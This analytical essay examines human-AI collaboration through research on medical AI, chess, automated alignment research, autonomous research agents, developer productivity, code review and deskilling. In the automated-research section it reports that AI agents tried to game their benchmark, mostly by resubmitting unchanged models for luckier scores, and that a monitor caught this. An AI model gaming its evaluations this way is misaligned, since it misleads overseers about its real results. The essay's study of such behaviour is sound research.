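Their most serious example is Air France Flight 447. In June 2009 its airspeed sensors froze over, and the autopilot switched itself off as designed. The startled crew suddenly had to fly by hand while facing at least nineteen warning and caution messages, and put a perfectly good aircraft into a fatal stall. Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, which projects flight data onto the pilot's view while the pilot keeps flying. They report that airlines have fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with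 this display than when they use automatic landing. (Pilots may use the two in different conditions, so this isn't a clean test.)

The argument explains the CheXpert result well, and even as AI improves, it will apply to any tool that still falls short. Autor and Manyika also claim that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless to be useful, which is true of elevators but not of work where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. A coding agent that fails one time in five can still save a programmer effort if an automatic test catches the failures.

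The person also doesn't need the final say over everything. *Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) describes work by Saghafian's laboratory and the Mayo Clinic on reducing transplant patients' risk of being readmitted to hospital. The researchers fed experts' intuition into a machine-learning model. This combined model did best, followed by the algorithm alone and then the experts. Even the best expert performed well below the algorithm but still had something to add. This is synergy in a case where the 2024 meta-analysis would suggest a loss, though the researchers built the experts' judgement into a model and did not have doctors work with an AI system in a close loop.

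A small invented example shows how a weaker partner can help. Suppose an AI system is confident about 80 per cent of cases and gets 97 per cent of them right. On the other 20 per cent it is unsure and gets only 62 per cent right, so its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. A doctor gets 75 per cent right on every kind of case. If she made all the decisions, accuracy would fall to 75 per cent. But if she decides only the cases where the system is unsure, the pair gets

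0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 75% = 92.6%.

The doctor improves the result even though the system is much more accurate than she is, but only if the system can identify the cases where it is uncertain and she doesn't defer to it in those cases. CheXpert's users did defer to it in such cases. CheXpert and the transplant model are much narrower than the general AI systems of late 2026. A system that can read both the scan and the patient's history reduces the doctor's advantage, though it can't use information that nobody has written down.

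### Chess and mathematics

Chess is the standard example of a weaker human improving a stronger machine. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. In a 2010 passage that Saghafian and Idan quote, former world champion Garry Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process had been superior both to a strong computer alone and to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. By process he meant how the players used their computers. In the formula's terms, Cramton and Stephen didn't need to understand chess better than their machines, as long as they knew when a machine's first choice deserved a longer look.

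Supporters of human-computer teams, often called centaurs, still cite freestyle chess as a success. Saghafian and Idan did so in 2024, relying on statements Kasparov made in 2010 and 2017. But chess programs have become far stronger since 2005, and one running on a laptop can now beat any human player. When a program almost never makes a mistake, a human partner who sometimes overrules it for a bad reason will worsen its results.

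It is hard to establish when human partners stopped improving the results of chess programs, though people often speak as if the date were known. Some point in the 2010s is plausible, but that is inferred from the programs' general progress, not from match results. To settle it, someone would have to enter the same program with and without a human partner, on the same hardware and with the same thinking time, and repeat this as the program improved. Even then the date might be unclear, because two nearly perfect players mostly draw, and the results would show little difference between a partner who helps slightly and one who does nothing.

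In some mathematical work in 2026, as in chess, a human no longer improves the result. When a system writes its proof in a formal language, as AlphaProof does, a program can check every step. In the formula's terms, the program catches every invalid proof and never rejects a valid one, so a mathematician who checks the same steps by hand adds nothing. She can contribute more by checking proofs in ordinary language, where a phrase such as "it is easy to see" can hide a gap.

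Unlike a chess player, though, a mathematician has to choose what to work on and figure out what a new proof teaches about other problems. She also has to make sure that a formal statement expresses what she meant, because a proof checker can only confirm that the proof establishes the statement. If the formal version of a conjecture leaves out a condition, a system may prove something true but useless. AI systems may get good at these tasks as well. A list of theorems that a system has proved won't show whether a person still helps, since it leaves out what the system and a mathematician would have proved together. Chess allowed that comparison in 2005, when human-computer teams and computers playing alone competed in the same tournaments.

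### Research that a benchmark can score

AI research includes some problems that are almost as well defined as a chess game. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for ways to train common faults out of language models. They studied ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users when they are wrong. For each fault the process was:

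1. Four agents survey the published research.
2. Five other agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, each propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions.
4. Each agent trains a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks.
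5. The agents post their results to a shared forum and try again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A method that raises a model's score from 40 to 85 out of 100 has closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the model on just one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

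For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20 per cent, but the first figure is the agents' best result, averaged over several runs, and the second is the average for six researchers. Anthropic adds that the agents' best method for deception did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, so the best ideas on each side were much closer than the two averages.

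The researchers also could not see a result and try again, while the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault. The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

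In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from one of the researchers' ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference to the scores. They were also no more original. On the two faults where the paper compares novelty, an AI judge rated the agents' winning methods 39 and 42 out of 100, and the human ideas 36 and 41.

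This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that a detailed human brief led an agent to build much harder benchmarks, because people contributed different things in the two experiments. In Li and colleagues' experiment, they specified what a benchmark should measure, while in this one they suggested how to score well on existing benchmarks. Together, the experiments suggest that human direction helps more with deciding what counts as success than with finding a way to achieve it. Neither is strong evidence about close feedback loops, because in the second experiment a person gave an idea at the start and never saw how it went.

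The agents' success depended on several decisions people had already made. People had chosen the ten faults, tested the benchmarks, and required each method to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The monitoring also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

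A good score may not hold up elsewhere either. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. The Decoder reported that those results disappeared in production. The newer methods have passed harder checks and also worked on a hidden benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, closing 65 per cent of its safety gap in about 60 hours. The released model, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72 per cent. Both figures cover only the ten faults that Chen and colleagues measured.

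### Research without a score

For much research, nobody can write the benchmark in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on this kind of work, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how a model for tabular data could detect that new data differ from earlier data. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on AI models, extra computing time and access to the web. The original researchers then graded its papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

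Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did the engineering themselves, apart from one software fault that people fixed. People also gave them an extra day and asked for clearer writing. Of eleven collaborators who predicted the outcome beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, so the engineering went better than most of them expected.

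The agents' first ideas were reasonable too. The original researchers noticed that these ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents rejected good ideas after small, weak experiments and then wrote papers about the negative results. The personas agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

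The agents also received repeated AI reviews of their drafts, which raised many of the same faults that the human experts later did, including the use of hand-picked examples. But the reviews listed those faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important, adding caveats when they should have started again. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, yet the agents never fundamentally changed course after the first ten hours.

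This seems like something a human partner in a close loop could help with. A researcher who checked the personas project after five hours could have told the agent to go back to the other methods it had planned to try. One early correction like that might have helped more than any number of corrections to the finished paper. But Kirgis and colleagues did not test this. Their agents worked alone and had to match human papers that had taken months, so the experiment shows that the agents fell short, but not how much an hour of human help would have changed the result.

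The study also covers only two papers, and its graders, who had already answered the question their own way, knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. The main problems did reappear when the researchers repeated one project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its own software. Newer systems show a hint of the same weakness. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives agents follow-up questions that, according to the original authors, have no known published answers. In early trials, its agents, which run on models considered frontier in August 2026, often stopped before completing a submission, so its designers now let them resume up to five times. Stopping early suggests poor judgement about when work is finished, but it doesn't show how good the finished work is.

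In biology, somebody still has to run the physical experiments, which no current software can do by itself. In May 2026, *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that help develop and test hypotheses. Ghareeb (2026) describes one of them, Robin, which his team applied to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested existing drugs that might treat the disease, researchers tested them in the laboratory, and Robin then analysed the data and proposed further experiments. FutureHouse (2025), the nonprofit that built Robin, reported that Robin also proposed a mechanism that nobody had previously suggested for the disease, as far as its developers knew.

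The other system, Google's Co-Scientist, involves people more during the process. Researchers regularly use their own judgement to direct it, according to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026). The article also notes that both groups mostly tested straightforward hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that". Both teams told Nature Asia (2026) that a scientist would always be in the loop.

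Humans "in the loop" do different jobs in Robin and Co-Scientist. Robin's developers chose the disease and needed people for the laboratory work, so the result depended on people, but this doesn't show that they improved the system's reasoning. Co-Scientist's users steer its reasoning. To find out whether this helps, researchers could run the system twice on the same disease, once with scientists directing it and once without, and test both lists of drugs in the laboratory. The testers should not know which list a drug came from.

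### Where a person still adds something

When a decision has a known set of possible answers and the AI system is clearly better at choosing among them, a person who reviews and can overrule every answer will probably lower the average accuracy. It makes more sense to give her the cases where the system has low confidence or where she has information it lacks. A hospital may still want a doctor to approve every diagnosis because somebody has to be responsible, but it shouldn't assume this makes the diagnoses more accurate. It can find out by recording the system's answer, the doctor's decision and what turned out to be true.

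It is harder to judge whether a human still improves the result in writing and design. The 2024 meta-analysis gave some reason to expect synergy there, and in the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI systems working alone performed about equally well at creation tasks. Partners of similar ability have more to offer each other than a strong one and a weak one, as long as their ideas differ.

In research with a trustworthy score, people seem to add little by suggesting methods, but a good deal by deciding what the score should measure and checking that a high score means what it appears to mean. The case for a close feedback loop is currently strongest in open-ended research, because the agents made their worst mistakes midway through the work, abandoning good ideas and continuing with bad ones. That case rests on two failed papers and an untested remedy. Researchers could test it by comparing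 an agent whose human partner checks in once a day with one whose partner works with it throughout, and having experts grade the papers without knowing which agent produced them.

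## Whether human time holds the work back

A person who works with an AI system throughout a project may improve the result but delay it so much that the improvement isn't worth the wait. Defenders of autonomous AI expect this problem to grow as AI gets faster, and a formula from computer engineering explains why.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of a whole process when only part of it gets faster. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that needs a person, and suppose an AI system does the rest *s* times as fast. Then

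speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

A research project might take 100 hours, 20 of which need a person to choose the question and judge the results. A system that works ten times as fast would do the other 80 hours of work in 8, so the project would take 28 hours and finish about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast system would leave the 20 human hours, so the project could never finish more than 5 times as fast. If only 5 of the 100 hours needed a person, the limit would be 20 times.

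| Speed of the AI system | Total time with 20 human hours | Speed-up | Person's share of the time | Speed-up with only 5 human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 hours | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 10 times | 28 hours | 3.6 | 71% | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 20.8 hours | 4.8 | 96% | 16.8 |
| No limit | 20 hours | 5 | 100% | 20 |

The person works at the same speed in the last row as in the first, but each minute spent waiting for her delays more work. In an hour of waiting, a system ten times as fast could have done work that took the original system ten hours, and one a hundred times as fast could have done a hundred hours' worth. A laboratory whose projects take 28 hours would gain more from letting the system take over half of her part (19 hours in all) than from buying a system ten times faster again (20.8 hours). The reason to look for human steps to remove therefore gets stronger as AI improves.

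The formula assumes that the person and the system take turns. In a close feedback loop they often work at the same time, as when a researcher reads the first fifty answers while the system produces the rest. If all the system's work overlapped with hers, the project would take 20 hours instead of 28, but the ceiling would stay at 5.

It also assumes that using AI creates no new work for her. Writing instructions, waiting and checking all take time. If they add a share *c* of the original time, the speed-up becomes

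1 / (*h* + *c* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

With 20 extra hours, the 28-hour project takes 48, and the speed-up falls to 2.1. With more than 72 extra hours, she would have finished sooner without AI.

When *Cyborgism* appeared in 2023, one reader raised this objection to close collaboration, commenting that Amdahl's law limits how far the method can go. Another explained the law with a cake, which a hundred people can prepare very quickly but which still needs about 30 minutes in the oven. The second reader accepted that fully autonomous AI would eventually outcompete people steering AI, but thought nobody had settled how far steering could go before then, and wanted better tools to extend it.

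### Trials with experienced programmers

Amdahl's law doesn't give the values of *h* and *c* in real work. People still stepped in on more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so *h* isn't zero, but that figure doesn't measure how long the interventions took. The best evidence on time comes from programming.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks were randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, although the developers had predicted that it would cut the time per task by 24 per cent and believed after the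 study that it had cut it by 20 per cent.

The extra human work may have outweighed what the AI saved, though we can't tell from the overall result how much of the delay came from checking, waiting or anything else. The result does show that people can be badly wrong about whether AI saves them time. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant admitted keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. The same developer thought it would be a mistake to keep citing the result even three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

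METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the change in time per task when developers could use AI:

| Group | Estimated change in time | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates rules out a slowdown, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to how AI was affecting developers' speed by then. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had withheld tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.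 METR thinks the true speed-up is likely to be larger than the estimates because these problems hide some of the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds speed-ups of between 5 and 25 per cent depending on the context, but its author deliberately chose values that lean high.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did something else while an agent worked. An agent might run for two hours, for example, and need only ten minutes of the developer's time for instructions and checking. A study of the bottleneck has to record both times, because the agent's running time matters when someone needs the result today, while the developer's time limits how many such tasks one person can handle.

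### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests.

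In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12 per cent came when a developer started using it, and the rest built up with use. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

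Because the company also had more developers, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times what it had been, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review as before.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
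| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and met the extra demand by approving more without comment. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

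So human time was a bottleneck, and the company overcame it partly by requiring less of people's time. That may have been sensible if most of the reviews that no longer took place had added little. The share of changes that developers undid did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They warn, however, that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, so problems may appear later. Most firms should expect smaller gains, because this company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

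Open-source projects show a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes that gap, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. The rate for a group that the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30 per cent, but it was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of their low rate. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise finds that most pull requests written by a person with AI close without an explicit review.

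### From code to finished software

A company can approve more code without releasing more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who took up an AI tool with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included many undetected AI users.

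They distinguish three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. "Sync" agents work while the developer watches and corrects them, which is almost a close feedback loop. "Async" agents take a task and return finished work, so using them is delegation. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 per cent. Adding sync agents brought the total rise to 140 per cent, and adding async agents brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent.

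That contrast slightly exaggerates the loss between coding and release. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect of async agents on releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30 per cent therefore appears to come from the other two kinds of tool, so it is fairer to compare it with the 140 per cent, though the gap is still large.

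Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with new human work, such as reviewing or testing. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. If *σ* is below 1, then even unlimited output from the earlier stage raises the output of the next by at most

(1/*h*)<sup>*σ*/(1 − *σ*)</sup>,

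where *h* now means the weight of human work in that stage. When *σ* is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ceiling is 1/*h*, just as in Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimate that *σ* is 0.25, which makes the exponent one-third. If human work has a weight of 20 per cent, unlimited code would then raise output by a factor of only 1.7, where Amdahl's law allows 5. The model gives a lower ceiling because it keeps the time people spend on the later stages fixed. Developers who save time on coding can move some of it to review and testing, and then output rises further.

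Human work may not be the whole explanation, though. Developers may have put more changes into each release, or may not have wanted to release more often. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may have needed more time to find them. In either case, removing the developers' reviewers wouldn't have produced more software that people use.

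### Slow people or slow tools

None of these studies tests whether a person should work with an AI system live or let it work alone. One AI developer has commented on this from its own experience, in the remark about "hands-on-keyboard" use that Thinking Machines Lab quotes in its case for interaction models. Thinking Machines credits the remark only to "a recent frontier model card", a company's description of a new model. Analytics Drift says the card is Anthropic's. Judging by the dates, the best guess is the card Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a month before Thinking Machines' post.

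The quoted passage, which favours long autonomous runs over live use, includes no figures, so the difference could be large or small, and it describes what some users felt about one model. Two explanations are possible:

- *The person is the limit.* The model does its best work in long stretches, and a person who keeps stepping in interrupts it and makes it wait.
- *The tools are the limit.* The developer built and trained the model to work alone, so it responds too slowly for live work. Thinking Machines holds this view.

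The passage gives some support to the second explanation, because the users complained that the model was slow. They were waiting for the machine, not holding it up as in Amdahl's law. The complaint also comes from a company that, unlike Thinking Machines, doesn't stand to profit from this explanation.

As tools get faster, human time may become the bottleneck again. If a programmer sends a model twenty messages, and she spends three minutes waiting for each reply and two minutes reading it, the session takes 100 minutes, of which she waits for 60. If each reply takes five seconds instead, the session takes under 42 minutes, and she spends about 96 per cent of that time reading. The faster model makes live work more pleasant and more useful, but her reading time is now the main limit on its speed.

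Programmers who can delegate still seem to find uses for live work. In Microsoft's data, Demirer and colleagues found that taking up an async agent was associated with a roughly fivefold increase in the use of sync agents. This doesn't prove that one leads to the other, because people may take up both at the start of a busy period.

### When an early check saves time

The usual argument for human involvement is that a few minutes of it early on can prevent a long run in the wrong direction. Whether that is true depends on how long the run takes.

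Imagine an agent that has a 30 per cent chance of misunderstanding the problem. If the researcher delegates, she reviews the result for an hour at the end. If it is wrong, the agent starts again, this time correctly, and she reviews the new result for another hour. Her alternative is to pause the agent a tenth of the way through and spend half an hour checking its direction, which catches four misunderstandings in five. When it does, the agent starts again immediately. Either way, she reviews the finished work. If *R* is the length of a full run in hours, the expected total times are:

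- delegation: 1.3*R* + 1.3
- with an early check: 1.084*R* + 1.56

| Length of a full run | Delegation | With an early check | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 27.3 hours | 23.2 hours | saves about 4 hours |
| 2 hours | 3.9 hours | 3.7 hours | saves about 10 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 1.6 hours | 1.8 hours | costs about 13 minutes |

The check saves the project time only when a run takes more than about 1 hour 12 minutes. In every row, it also takes about 16 more minutes of the researcher's own time, so if she has other work waiting, she might reasonably skip it even when a run takes two hours.

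This defence gets weaker as AI gets faster, if the tasks stay the same size. A mistake that wastes twelve minutes of computing hardly matters. But people tend to give faster systems bigger tasks, so runs may stay long. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked for six days and never fundamentally changed course after the first ten hours. Half an hour of human attention could save the most in runs like these. The calculation also assumes that she can recognise a wrong direction as soon as she sees the result. In open-ended research, a wrong result may look convincing for months, and then catching the mistake early is worth far more than the computing time it saves.

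### Checking a sample

People don't have to check everything. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a week, 20 of them seriously flawed, and a reviewer has time to read 100 properly. If she picks at random, she will see about two of the flawed ones. That gives her a rough idea of how often the agents go wrong, but about 18 flawed changes get through. Random checking by itself therefore suits work in which a single flaw does little harm.

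An AI reviewer can direct her to the changes that look most dangerous. If 15 of the 20 flaws are among the 100 changes it ranks highest, she sees those 15 in the same amount of time. Neither the agent nor the AI reviewer identified the other five as suspicious, and if the two systems tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, those five may include the worst. She should therefore keep some of her time for checking changes picked at random, which can reveal what the ranking misses. The company in He and colleagues' study moved quickly to automated review, but its data can't yet show what the automated reviewers overlooked.

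Checking only a sample of results works well when human time is the bottleneck in quality control. It does much less for human-AI symbiosis. A laboratory that relies on it is mostly delegating, because a person who reads one result in ten can't steer the other nine, and sees even that one only after the agent has finished it.

### Speed and value

People also want more from their work than speed. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked one question about how much faster AI made people and three about how much it increased the value of what they produced, though it warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. Gains in speed and value can easily differ. Some developers in METR's second trial said they chose different tasks when they had agents, and some said the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, depended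 on whether they could use AI. Measuring only how long the work takes misses these changes, whether they make the work better or worse.

A slower partnership may therefore be worth having if it leads to a better question or a sounder result. That justifies waiting for a person only when she improves the work. The delay is also easier to accept for a researcher without competitors than for one who expects a rival to finish first.

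### A comparison at equal cost

To find out whether close collaboration is worth its cost, researchers would have to give it and delegation the same budget. Otherwise the close loop may do better only because it uses more human time, or delegation may look efficient only because nobody counted the computing. An experiment could allow $2,000 for each research project, with a researcher's time at $100 an hour, and assign projects at random to three groups:

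| Group | Human time | Money left for computing | How the researcher uses her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close loop | 12 hours | $800 | throughout the project |
| Long brief and review | 12 hours | $800 | only at the start and end |
| Delegation | 3 hours | $1,700 | a short brief, then choosing the best of several attempts |

The first two groups differ only in when the person takes part, so comparing them would show whether feedback during the work is better than the same amount of attention before and after it. Comparing the close loop with delegation would show whether nine more hours of human time are worth more than $900 of extra computing. Experts would grade the results without knowing which group each project came from, and the software would record human time and total time.

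The researchers could also run half the projects in each group on a faster version of the same model. If the faster model helped the close loop much more than it helped delegation, slow tools would have been a large part of the problem. Otherwise, the first explanation of the model card's remark would look stronger.

The experiment could adopt precautions that METR is considering after its own experience, namely fixed tasks, shorter and more intensive experiments, and higher pay. These should reduce the number of people who drop out or withhold their favourite work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the experiment would need about 64 projects in each group, or 192 across all three. At $2,000 each, the projects would cost $384,000, excluding graders' pay, and the researchers would have to repeat at least part of the work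 when a much better model came out.

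## Whether the loop strengthens or weakens people's skill and control

An experiment that compares single projects would miss any change in the researcher. After a year of working with an AI system, she may be better or worse at judging its work, and either change will affect every later project.

### Two loops

The change could go either way, depending on small habits. In the first loop:

1. She works out her own answer before she sees the system's.
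2. She compares the two, and later finds out which was right.
3. Her judgement improves, so she catches more of the system's mistakes and gives it better instructions.
4. The system's work improves, and the cases on which they still disagree are harder and teach her more.

In the second loop:

1. She looks at the system's answer first, and it is usually right.
2. She stops working out her own, because that takes effort and rarely changes anything.
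3. With less practice, she judges worse and misses more of the system's mistakes.
4. She trusts her own answers less, so she relies on the system more.

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, call the second loop a vicious cycle. As a person gets out of practice at finding things out for herself, doing so takes more effort, so she asks the machine instead. The machine learns about her surroundings only through her, and it adapts its guesses to her view of them, which makes them more plausible to her. They compare the end state to parasitism, since the machine gains information while the person loses an ability. Their evidence is a computer simulation, which can't show how often people fall into the cycle.

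A small model shows how the same person could end up in either loop. Let *s* be the share of cases she would judge correctly alone, and *p* the share she works out for herself. Suppose that each month

change in *s* = *g* × *p* × (1 − *s*) − *f* × (1 − *p*) × *s*,

where *g* is how much she learns from practice and *f* is how fast unused skill fades. If she works out only the cases she feels able to judge, *p* is roughly equal to *s*, and the formula simplifies to (*g* − *f*) × *s* × (1 − *s*). Her skill then grows if *g* is larger than *f* and shrinks if it is smaller.

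Suppose she starts out judging 60 per cent of cases correctly and *f* is 0.05. If she tries each case before seeing the system's answer and soon learns the true answer, *g* might be 0.10, and after a year she would judge 73 per cent correctly. If she sees the system's answer first, she learns less from each case, so *g* might be 0.03, and after a year she would be down to 54 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real skills don't drift all the way to zero or to perfection. A partnership that did better than the system alone in January could do worse than it by December, because she would be catching fewer of the system's errors and changing more of its right answers to wrong ones.

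### Colonoscopies with and without AI

The best-known evidence for the second loop comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unaided colonoscopies by 19 doctors in the three months before and after AI software was introduced. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

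| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. In 1,000 unaided examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 60 fewer patients. The third row shows that even with the software on, the doctors' detection rate was no higher than their old unaided rate, and may have been lower. If the software caused the fall, it was partly making up for a loss it had caused. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials could then overstate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with doctors whose unaided work has already got worse.

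There are good reasons to doubt that the software caused the whole fall. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and different patients may have fewer adenomas. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also saw the largest falls, which could happen by chance if their first few months were unusually good. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

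A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

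| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues expected the gain to last, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant change from the first phase to the third in either group. The trial could easily have missed a modest change, since one inexperienced doctor did only 14 examinations in the third phase. The inexperienced group also had about 17 more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

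The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they worked unaided, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit Budzyń and colleagues' guess that doctors used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, which would mean they had lost attention more than ability. Even a temporary loss is a problem for human-AI symbiosis, because the partnership is meant to last and the person may never be away from the system long enough to recover.

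### Learning with the answers at hand

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning, because researchers have randomly assigned who gets AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four mathematics lessons, the pupils practised with their usual notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that teachers helped design to give hints instead of answers. Then they all took an exam without AI.

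| Practised with | Practice score, compared with notes | Exam score, compared with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | about the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success, and the pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. The hints prevented this loss of learning, but pupils who received them did no better in the exam than pupils who had used notes, despite doing more than twice as well in practice.

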